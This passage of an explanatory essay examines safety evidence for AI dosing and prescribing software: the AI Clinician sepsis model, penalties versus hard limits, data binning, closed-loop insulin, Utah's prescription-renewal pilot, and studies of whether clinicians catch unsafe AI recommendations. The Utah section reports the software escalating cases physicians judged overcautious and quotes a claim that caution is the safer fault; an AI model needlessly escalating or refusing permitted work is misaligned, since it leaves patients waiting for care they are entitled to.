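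That reply shows that the AI Clinician didn't simply learn to withhold treatment, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were otherwise comparable with the rest. Komorowski and colleagues also concede in it that the method can rate a plainly bad policy above real care. They answered other criticisms well. Their critics had used only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both treatments, and had built a model of their own. The original design also had a safeguard, which limited the software to actions that doctors took relatively often. Doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, but 5% of the time or less in the other 237, almost a third.

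Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready as a medical device". Later sepsis models have not settled the matter, because they also depend on off-policy evaluation, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* states that reliable benchmarks "remain elusive".

### Four hazardous scenarios and a 30-point penalty

Several of the AI Clinician's developers worked with safety engineers from York to measure how often the software recommended something dangerous (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*). They used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazardous scenarios, covering too little and too much of each treatment, then examined 984,269 decision points in intensive care records. The pressures below are in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to the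 patient's fluid level.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Treatment that counts as unsafe | How often clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean blood pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Too little fluid | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
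| Too much fluid | Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained | More than 240 mL an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The researchers then retrained the model with a new reward, which still depended on survival but subtracted 30 points each time a recorded decision fell into one of the four scenarios. They found by trial and error that 30 points were needed to change the model's behaviour. In 2019 the developers had defended a reward based on long-term survival alone, arguing that chasing good blood pressure readings can harm patients. The new version kept that goal but added an immediate penalty for the most obvious mistakes.

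Clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions by these definitions, or 2.2% of the total. (The rows of the table add up to 1,000 more, perhaps because some decisions fit two scenarios.) At the same decision points, the original model recommended an unsafe treatment 20,079 times and the retrained model 18,929 times, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians and about 6% fewer than the original model. The original model did better than clinicians in three scenarios, and in the one about too little fluid the difference was not statistically significant. The significance tests overstate the certainty because they treated each decision as independent, although many came from the same patient.

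The improvement is real but narrow, because the researchers measured it on the same four scenarios they had penalised. Those tests can't show whether the retrained model became more dangerous in other ways. Its behaviour did change more widely, for instance by recommending low doses of vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues list hazards they had not yet covered, such as giving extra fluid to a patient with heart failure. They also left two parts of AMLAS, data management and testing in the field, out of the study, so the work supplies only part of a safety case.

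They concluded that making the policy safer had reduced performance only slightly, since its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. These figures are weak evidence because the new reward subtracts points for unsafe doses, so the two models' scores are on different scales and some fall was inevitable. A fairer comparison would score both models on survival alone.

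The values are also hard to believe as predictions. In the 2018 study, survival counted as +100 and death as −100. If the same scale applied in 2022, and we ignore the small discount for later rewards, a value of 99.5 would mean that about one patient in 400 died, and a value of 0 would mean that half did. In the original data, roughly one in five died. At best, the estimates rank the policies, and even the ranking is uncertain because of the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation.

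### Discouraging a dose and forbidding it

About 1.9% of the retrained model's recommendations were still unsafe by the study's definition. An intensive care unit with 20 patients, each getting a recommendation every four hours, would see about two unsafe recommendations a day. Researchers at Imperial College London have tested in simulation whether doctors notice unsafe recommendations.

A penalty leaves such doses in place because the software weighs it against other factors. For a patient with a mean pressure of 50, the model might score no treatment at 70 points and a low dose of vasopressor at 35. A 30-point penalty lowers the score for no treatment to 40, so the model still recommends it. Grouping patients may weaken the penalty further in a model that assigns one action to each state, as the 2018 version did. If only one in ten patients in a state has a pressure below 55, the average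 penalty for withholding treatment in that state is 3 points instead of 30.

A hard limit is applied outside this calculation. The model ranks its 25 options, a separate program removes those that the definition forbids, and the screen shows the highest-ranked option left. The count of 18,929 would necessarily fall to zero. Engineers call this shielding, and Imrie and colleagues list it among the standard techniques of safe reinforcement learning. Another is constrained optimisation, in which the software maximises its reward while keeping the expected total of unsafe events below a set threshold. Because this limits only the average, an individual patient can still receive an unsafe recommendation.

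Shielding depends on accurate measurements. If a faulty sensor shows a pressure of 50 in a patient whose true pressure is 80, the limit rules out giving him no treatment. The best remaining option may also be one that doctors rarely chose, so the model's estimate of its value would rest on few cases. In that situation, the software could show the doctor which limit it reached instead of a dose. She would have to decide without a recommendation, but she would know that the case is unusual.

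### Patients who need an unusual dose

The main objection to fixed limits is that some patients need doses that would harm most others. Festor and colleagues give the example of a patient whose brain arteries spasm after bleeding around the brain. Doctors may deliberately use vasopressors to raise this patient's blood pressure well above normal, and a limit on vasopressors when blood pressure is already high could prevent that. Similarly, a limit of 60 units of insulin a day would stop the mistaken 72 units for the 80 kg patient, but also the correct dose for someone who has needed 150 units a day for years.

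This problem seems substantial, because clinicians left low blood pressure untreated at 54% of the decision points where it occurred, and this scenario accounts for about 70% of all the decisions in the table. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill, with lower organ failure scores, and suggest that doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. The data probably still included some patients near the end of life. The study didn't examine whether patients did worse after decisions it classed as unsafe. Its counts therefore measure departures from an expert definition, and some of those departures were probably good care.

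How much this matters depends on what the limit restricts. If it applies only to the recommendation, a doctor can still prescribe a higher dose, so the patient with arterial spasm loses only the software's advice. A hard limit on the pump blocks that dose unless someone changes the setting. In a closed-loop system, the limit restricts what the patient receives until someone steps in. Strict limits are therefore easiest to justify for software that only advises, although a dangerous dose does the most harm where nobody reviews it.

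Limits can also take account of the patient. The software could allow more vasopressor once a doctor has recorded the arterial spasm, or compare insulin with what the patient took at home, but only if the relevant fact is in the record. A soft limit avoids that requirement, but it relies on a human reviewer again, and each unnecessary warning gives her more reason to dismiss the next. It is sensible to have hard limits block only doses that no patient could need, and to set soft limits inside them. Such hard limits catch fewer errors when the range of correct doses is wide. If some patients need 0.05 units of a drug and others need 0.5, a limit of 0.5 lets a tenfold error through for the first group.

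### A choice in data preparation

Safety also depends on decisions that developers make before they train the model, some of which look routine. Staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most reinforcement learning methods are designed for evenly spaced steps. Developers therefore often average the records over fixed periods, which is called temporal resampling or binning. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* and found temporal resampling in 43. The AI Clinician, for example, used four-hour steps, which its developers acknowledged in 2019 were "quite coarse".

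Binning, which groups a patient's records into fixed time periods, can make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a patient's glucose reaches 13 mmol/L at 10:10 and the nurse raises the insulin at 10:24. With four-hour periods, both events fall between 8:00 and 12:00. Developers usually pair each action with the average from the previous period to avoid using information from after the decision. If glucose averaged 7 between 4:00 and 8:00, the nurse appears to have raised insulin when glucose was normal, and the high reading appears to have followed. Software trained on this data could learn that more insulin raises glucose. Averaging can also hide dangerous readings, since 3 and 11 average to a normal 7.

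Frost and colleagues looked for such reversals in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They took cases in which staff had raised insulin after a high reading or cut it after a low one, typically within about 15 minutes. Binning the data into time periods reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of these cases, and longer periods made the problem worse.

The researchers tested whether this affected treatment in a trial of 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal studies. A program simulating a competent but imperfect clinician adjusted insulin at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers trained three kinds of model on the program's records, once with the original timing and once after resampling, then had each model treat virtual patients not used in its training.

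The two reinforcement learning methods outperformed the simulated clinician when they learned from the original timing. Every model trained on data grouped into four-hour bins did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than models trained on the unprocessed records. Off-policy evaluation on the binned data did not reveal this, because it relied on the same distorted records and predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved. With the original timing, its predictions were reasonably accurate.

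These results show that a developer can follow common practice, get an encouraging estimate and still have a model that treats patients worse than the clinicians it learned from. They don't prove that the AI Clinician would harm patients, since it treats a different condition and uses a different method. The simulation also spaced decisions at random, whereas real staff return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original timing and using methods that account for how long each dose lasted.

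A limit on the dose wouldn't reliably catch this fault, because an insulin rate that suited the patient's glucose four hours ago can be ordinary and still be wrong now. Developers have to test the model under realistic timing to find the problem before patients are at risk. They can do this in a simulator or by silent running, in which the model works on live patient data but staff cannot see its output. In the review by Frost and colleagues, 45 of the 50 studies had tested their models only on historical records.

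## The case for withdrawing human review in stages

Old records and simulators can't fully show how dosing software will behave in use, so some of the evidence has to come from treating patients. Supporters of staged autonomy would start with a clinician approving every decision and reduce that review as good results accumulate. They argue that permanent review has its own risks, because clinicians are scarce and a patient who waits for approval may go without a drug.

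A rough inequality sets out the trade. Reviewing each decision before it takes effect is worthwhile if

e × c × H > D + T

Here e is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of these errors that the reviewer catches, and H is the average harm from a wrong decision. D is the average harm from waiting for the review, and T is the good the reviewer could have done for other patients in that time.

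In an invented example, one decision in 100 is wrong and reviewers catch half of those, so review stops one wrong decision in every 200 decisions. If waiting for review makes one patient in 50 run out of tablets for a few days, four patients run out for each wrong decision stopped. Whether review is worthwhile then depends on the drug. A wrong decision about an anticoagulant can cause a fatal bleed, but a few days without it can cause a stroke. Supporters of staged withdrawal tie the system's autonomy to evidence because experience can show that its error rate is low. They also need some idea of how many errors reviewers catch, how often waiting interrupts treatment, and how much harm each error and each interruption causes, all of which are harder to measure.

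### Closed-loop insulin

The best precedent is the automated insulin pump. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and a program called the controller sets the next small dose. Many controllers, including the one in the Omnipod 5, use model predictive control. The program contains a model of how glucose responds to insulin, and it searches for the series of doses over the next hour or so that makes a sum like this as small as possible:

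Σ (predicted glucose − target)² + λ Σ (dose − usual background dose)²

Every dose must lie between zero and a maximum. The number λ sets how strongly the program avoids unusual doses. The pump delivers only the first dose in the series. Five minutes later, a new reading arrives and the program recalculates the whole series, so a poor forecast affects only the small amount of insulin delivered before the next measurement.

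Users can check the behaviour of Control-IQ, a controller from the US company Tandem. In its standard mode, the controller forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and acts on the forecast.

| Forecast glucose (mmol/L) | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Below 3.9 | Stops background insulin |
| 3.9 to 6.25 | Reduces it |
| 6.25 to 8.9 | Keeps the rate that the user programmed |
| 8.9 to 10.0 | Increases it |
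| Above 10.0 | Increases it and may add a correction dose |

The controller gives a correction dose at most once an hour, delivers only 60% of the amount it calculates, and never gives more than 6 units at a time. If the controller loses the sensor signal for 20 minutes, the pump returns to the programmed rate. The user still has to enter meals and confirm the insulin for them.

Regulators expanded this autonomy by function and by patient group. In 2013 the FDA approved a Medtronic pump whose only automatic function was to stop insulin when glucose fell too low. In 2016 it approved the MiniMed 670G, the first pump that also raised and lowered background insulin automatically, but only for people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes. The study behind that approval followed 124 people for three months without a comparison group. The approval was extended to children from the age of seven in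 2018. Control-IQ added automatic correction doses in 2019. The Omnipod 5 became available to children from the age of two in 2022, and the FDA extended its use to adults with type 2 diabetes in 2024. In England and Wales, the health-technology body NICE recommended closed-loop systems for many people with type 1 diabetes in 2023.

The evidence improved over time. In 2019, Brown and colleagues published a six-month trial in which 112 people used Control-IQ and 56 used a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. Time with glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61% to 71% in the Control-IQ group, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the other group. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but one Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by too little insulin.

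Fast feedback helps protect these patients. The iLet, an insulin pump the FDA cleared in 2023, needs only the user's body weight to start. Someone who typed 180 kg instead of 80 would probably get too much insulin at first, but the controller would cut the dose within hours in response to falling glucose readings, even if nobody noticed the error.

Closed-loop insulin is an imperfect precedent for withdrawing clinicians' review, because doctors never approved each dose for people with type 1 diabetes living at home. The patients dosed themselves many times a day, and the controller took over that work. This is evidence that software can safely set doses of one drug within limits, but it doesn't show what happens when a hospital removes an existing check.

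### Titration in hospital

In 2018 Bally and colleagues reported a hospital trial in 136 adults with diabetes who needed insulin on general wards in Britain and Switzerland. For about half of them, a closed-loop system set the insulin without any information about meals. The rest had usual care, with staff adjusting injections. Glucose was between 5.6 and 10.0 mmol/L for 66% of the time with the system and 42% with usual care, and neither group had severe hypoglycaemia. Glucommander, a program for insulin infusions that dates from the 1980s, automates less. A doctor orders the treatment once and the software sets a new infusion rate after each blood test, but a nurse still takes the reading and changes the pump. In 2005 its developers reported more than 120,000 hours of use.

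Blood-pressure drugs suit this approach because noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, acts within a minute or two and wears off almost as fast. In a trial published in 2021, Joosten and colleagues tested a controller, together with software that advised on fluids, in 38 patients during major surgery. Patients treated this way spent 1.2% of the operation with low blood pressure, compared with 21.5% when staff adjusted the drug by hand. In 2022 Desebbe and colleagues reported a similar result for 40 patients in intensive care after heart surgery, with figures of 1.4% and 12.5% over two hours.

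These controllers have a much easier task than the AI Clinician. A doctor chooses the target pressure and the controller only has to hold it, whereas the AI Clinician had to infer which treatment would keep a patient alive for 90 days. The trials measured time near the target, which is what the controllers are built to improve, and were far too small to show whether fewer patients died. Specialist staff were close by throughout the trials.

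### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has been piloting the staged removal of human review outside hospitals since January 2026. Software from Doctronic may renew a licensed clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or alter a treatment plan.

The state's case for the pilot is based on access to care. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents the pilot as a way to reduce the delays that make patients miss their medication. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Doctronic's proposal, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), says that all but five of the state's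 counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of their area. The office can suspend enforcement of particular state rules for one company for a limited time, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox.

The agreement describes the process in detail.

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software compares the label with Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
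3. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the case, which means passing it to a physician.
5. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can also refer it to a physician, as the patient can at any point.

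The October 2025 agreement required a physician to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would review every decision afterwards, and from then on 5–10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to the next stage, so successful blood-pressure renewals no longer count towards antidepressants.

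Accounts of the next step differ. In April the state still described a review of prescriptions soon after they are issued, but Dinsmore reports random sampling of about 10% after the first 250 renewals in a drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% for the second phase. If that figure is right, physicians will check about a tenth as many renewals in that phase as the original agreement required.

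### Five months of results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 31% of the escalations overcautious.

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, where the physician wanted more information |
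| Software escalated (280) | 193 | 87, judged overcautious |

The 65 renewals that the first physician did not approve matter most for safety, because without prior review they would have gone to the pharmacy. They were not necessarily mistakes. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, quoting the state's data sheet, gives the example of a physician who wanted confirmatory laboratory results. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%, leaving about 22 of the 720 renewals that neither physician approved.

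The higher figure deserves less weight. According to Fierce Healthcare, only cases where the first physician had doubts got a second look, which can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fair check would also send some approved renewals to a second physician, who might object to a few. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, the sample was small, and neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases.

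*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as with each other, and that an outside evaluation had begun. Agreement between doctors is a reasonable measure for matters of judgement, but the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the software and both physicians could agree on the renewal and all be wrong, just as a pharmacist can miss a dosing error when the pharmacist and the doctor rely on the same wrong weight.

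Too much caution is the safer fault, and the state's data sheet describes it as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the software to approve more cases. This would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but the 91% figure applies only to the software as it is now. The newly approved cases would be ones the software had previously treated as doubtful, so physicians would have to do a new round of reviews on them.

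According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state about three months into the pilot. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

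According to the same page, the office had no robust evidence of benefit. The first phase was unlikely to produce much, because each renewal still had to wait for a physician, which was the delay the pilot was meant to remove. The national figures don't supply that evidence either. Doctronic and the state cite an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year from patients not taking their medication, but people miss doses for many reasons. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, and he includes patients who can't afford the drug.

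### The licensing board's request

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also disputed that renewals are routine, saying that each one requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and interactions. They warned that without this review, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

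The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a licensed physician was still checking every renewal, and that the board should have acted through a public meeting. They invited board members to examine the data and comment on future proposals, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

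The reply was a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger that April, but a weaker one to the board's wider concern, because it relied on full physician review, the safeguard the pilot is meant to remove. Other critics focused on the later phases. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, objected to any renewal without a physician's review at the time, since a refill request can be when someone notices that a patient is getting worse. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that staged designs replace continuous human review with occasional checks.

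Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. But TechTarget reports that she also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the first version faced.

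Some of the criticism led to changes. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended that Doctronic remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, which has since come off the list. For the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file. These proposals would restore some human review for riskier drugs, so a staged approach can add review as well as withdraw it.

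### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah first allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes exclusions for antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, and immediate escalation if a patient shows signs of suicidality or mania. On 5 October 2026, Utah added three more companies to the programme.

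August AI will renew existing prescriptions, starting with about 148 drugs, and is not allowed to change doses. The state attached conditions that the first pilot lacked, including better links to patients' records and third-party evaluation, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Expect Fitness will use AI to draft pelvic-floor exercise plans, which physical therapists will review at first.

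Nolla Health's software goes beyond continuing existing treatment, because it may recommend new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The state limits it to approved drugs that patients apply to the skin. A poorly chosen acne cream rarely does serious harm, and the software doesn't have to calculate a dose for each patient. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), another law firm's account, describes phased oversight by licensed clinicians for all three companies.

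State leaders again cited a shortage of providers. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Intermountain and University of Utah Health signed agreements that let their departments propose pilots. But they don't necessarily want to withdraw human review. Jim Hotaling, the university system's innovation chief, told FOX 13 News that the goal was "not to take the human out of the loop".

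### A federal standard of "better than today"

The federal government has also moved towards the staged approach. On 13 November 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the main public health insurance programmes, published a non-binding roadmap for what the administration calls clinical super intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the roadmap favours phased adoption, beginning with low-risk uses, and would replace differing state rules with a national standard.

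Under the CMS roadmap, the test for new systems is whether they are "better than today". This is less strict than demanding near-perfect safety, because it counts the failings of present care, including long waits and missed diagnoses, as harms of doing nothing. The National Law Review infers from this, and from the roadmap's emphasis on monitoring after introduction, that CMS may support early adoption even where some risks remain.

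Applying the standard requires deciding which patients' care today to use as the comparison. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. Without an automated renewal, one of these adults may get no tablets at all. Someone with a regular doctor who knows their kidney results has a much better alternative. The software could be better than today's care for the first patient and worse for the second, and an average over both would hide the difference.

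It also requires good measurements of existing care, which are often missing. The memorandum says that covering clinicians in ordinary practices approve many refills with little individual review, but that national data on this are limited. One speaker at an industry event described in Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* wanted only the reporting needed to show that the technology works, does no harm and reaches a better-than-today standard. Even that could mean a lot of reporting, since it takes outcome figures both with and without the software.

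### Do renewals tell us anything about dosing?

Critics make a strong argument that success with renewals doesn't carry over to drugs that need individual doses. Renewal software only approves or rejects a dose that a clinician has already chosen. For the 80 kg patient recorded as 180 kg, it would repeat the old dose and never use the wrong weight in a calculation. A pilot could therefore process 100,000 renewals without testing the weight-based calculation that turned 32 units into 72.

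Escalation is also easier for renewals. A patient who asks for a refill usually has some tablets left, so the software can pass a doubtful case to a physician at little risk. In intensive care, the patient's blood pressure keeps changing while a controller waits, so waiting can itself be risky.

The licensing board's letter points out that repeating a dose is itself a decision about the dose, and it can be the wrong one if the patient's kidneys have weakened since the last visit. The state's memorandum largely concedes this. It accepts that whether a long-term drug and its current dose still suit the patient depends on changes that neither Surescripts nor a single conversation with the software reliably captures, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is the pilot's field.

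The state replies that it has excluded the drugs for which this matters most, including injectables and anything that needs routine laboratory monitoring. These exclusions reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the list in the signed agreement doesn't fully match the state's description. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set from blood tests, and metformin, which can be unsafe when the kidneys fail. The memorandum names thyroid tests and kidney function among the results that a Surescripts record lacks. It also proposes that Doctronic have a recent blood test on file for chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the same list.

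Supporters of staged autonomy needn't claim that evidence for one use carries over to another. According to Utah's FAQ, the state requires more evidence as the risk rises, and under the rule of 250 prescriptions for each drug group, success with one group already isn't enough for the next. On this view, a hospital that wanted software to set heparin doses would start again with full review and collect evidence on heparin. The trials of insulin and noradrenaline controllers show that researchers can gather such evidence directly.

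But those two drugs are favourable cases, because staff can agree on a target in advance, measure the effect within minutes and correct a wrong dose soon afterwards. Levothyroxine, by contrast, takes about six weeks to settle at a new level. A clinic that approved 50 software-chosen doses a week would approve 300 before the first patient's blood test could show whether the dose was right.

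## Do clinicians notice an unsafe dose?

When a blood test can't reveal a wrong dose for weeks, the clinician who reads the recommendation may be the only person able to stop it in time. How often clinicians catch wrong doses matters to all three views. A high catch rate supports review as the main safeguard, while a low one favours making the dose safe before review and means a hospital would lose less by withdrawing review.

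The most direct test took place in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues had 38 intensive-care physicians each do a simulated ward round of six patients with sepsis. Of the 228 trials, 76 included an unsafe recommendation.

### The Imperial College simulation

Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the nurse. The doctor assessed the patient and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. A screen then showed a recommendation that appeared to come from software, with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription. The researchers had written every recommendation. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a steep rise in vasopressor for a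 patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

Finally, the researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (44 of 152). They were answering a hypothetical question and did not have to intervene at a pump.

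The study's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, because it counts seven more cases in which the doctor would not have stopped the dose but wanted a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior would most likely have rejected the dose. That is plausible on a well-staffed ward, but the simulation had no senior to consult, so 83% is the better estimate of what a doctor does alone. In the remaining six cases, the doctor neither stopped the dose nor asked for help.

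Experience made little difference to how often doctors stopped unsafe recommendations. Those with under five years in intensive care stopped 79% and more senior doctors stopped 83%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The junior doctors asked for a second opinion much more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28% for the senior doctors. If those requests also count as catching the unsafe dose, the juniors caught 94% and the seniors 91%. A hospital would lose part of that protection if its junior doctors used such software at night with nobody to call.

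Experience has mattered more in other tasks. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

The Imperial researchers also tested pressure from a colleague. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors (5%), both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 1% to 18%. The nurse was a stranger to the doctors, and a trusted colleague might change more minds, in either direction.

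### How far advice moves the dose

A doctor can reject a recommendation and still drift towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this with a simple ratio:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

An influence score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Suppose she intends to give 0.10 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline, the software recommends 0.50, and she settles on 0.18. Her score is (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.2. Refusing the fivefold increase would count as a successful stop, but the patient still gets 80% more than the doctor first intended.

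The doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of the 228 trials, and the influence score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. After safe advice, the fluid dose changed by an average of 80 mL an hour and the vasopressor dose by 0.01 µg/kg/min. After unsafe advice, the average changes were 40 mL an hour and 0.08 µg/kg/min. Unsafe recommendations were often far from the doses the doctors had in mind, so even a modest influence could change the dose a lot. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to ask for a second opinion, which would give someone else a chance to correct the dose.

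An earlier experiment from the same group suggests that doctors respond this way to ordinary advice too. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed 86 intensive-care doctors sepsis cases on a computer. Depending on the case, the doctor was given no help, what other doctors had prescribed, the software's dose, or that dose with a list of the measurements that had most influenced it.

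| What the doctor saw | Change in fluid (mL/h) | Change in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Software's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| Software's dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are relative to doctors who had no help with the same patients. The colleagues and the software suggested different doses, so the results don't show that doctors trust machines more than colleagues. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, and the explanation made no difference there. Neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their years of experience predicted how closely they followed it.

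### What explanations contribute

Explanations are meant to help a doctor who sees an odd dose notice that the reason for it doesn't fit the patient, and reject it. To find out whether this happens, the Imperial team had the 38 doctors in the simulation wear eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe.

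When the advice was unsafe, almost all the doctors' extra fixations were on the recommended dose. Each explanation drew 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference too small to be reliable with 19 doctors. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice.

This suggests that the clinicians caught unsafe doses by comparing them with their own, but not necessarily that they were careless. They had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so an extreme recommendation stood out at once. However, that check fails when both doses are based on the same wrong weight.

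The researchers showed the same explanations with each patient's safe and unsafe doses, so their experiment did not test whether an explanation of a real fault would have helped doctors notice it. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. In the 2023 experiment, too, doctors' ratings did not predict whether they followed the explained advice. A manufacturer's survey showing that doctors like its explanations is therefore poor evidence that the explanations protect patients.

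Studies of other drugs have had mixed results. Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, paired correct and deliberately wrong antidepressant recommendations with different explanations. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the explanations did not protect clinicians against the wrong recommendations.

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), specialists corrected an insulin-dosing system's explanations until they matched medical knowledge. With the system's help, junior clinicians chose doses more accurately, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident, which could make the senior clinicians slower to question a wrong dose.

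### Why 83% may be too high for ordinary practice

The unsafe doses in the simulation were meant to be obvious. When other doctors tested the cases beforehand, they agreed with the researchers about what was safe 93% of the time. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an unsafe dose may overstate how often doctors would stop a wrong dose. Few doctors who knew a patient's weight would miss a dose of 72 units of insulin when he needed 32, but they would be much less likely to notice a dose of 40.

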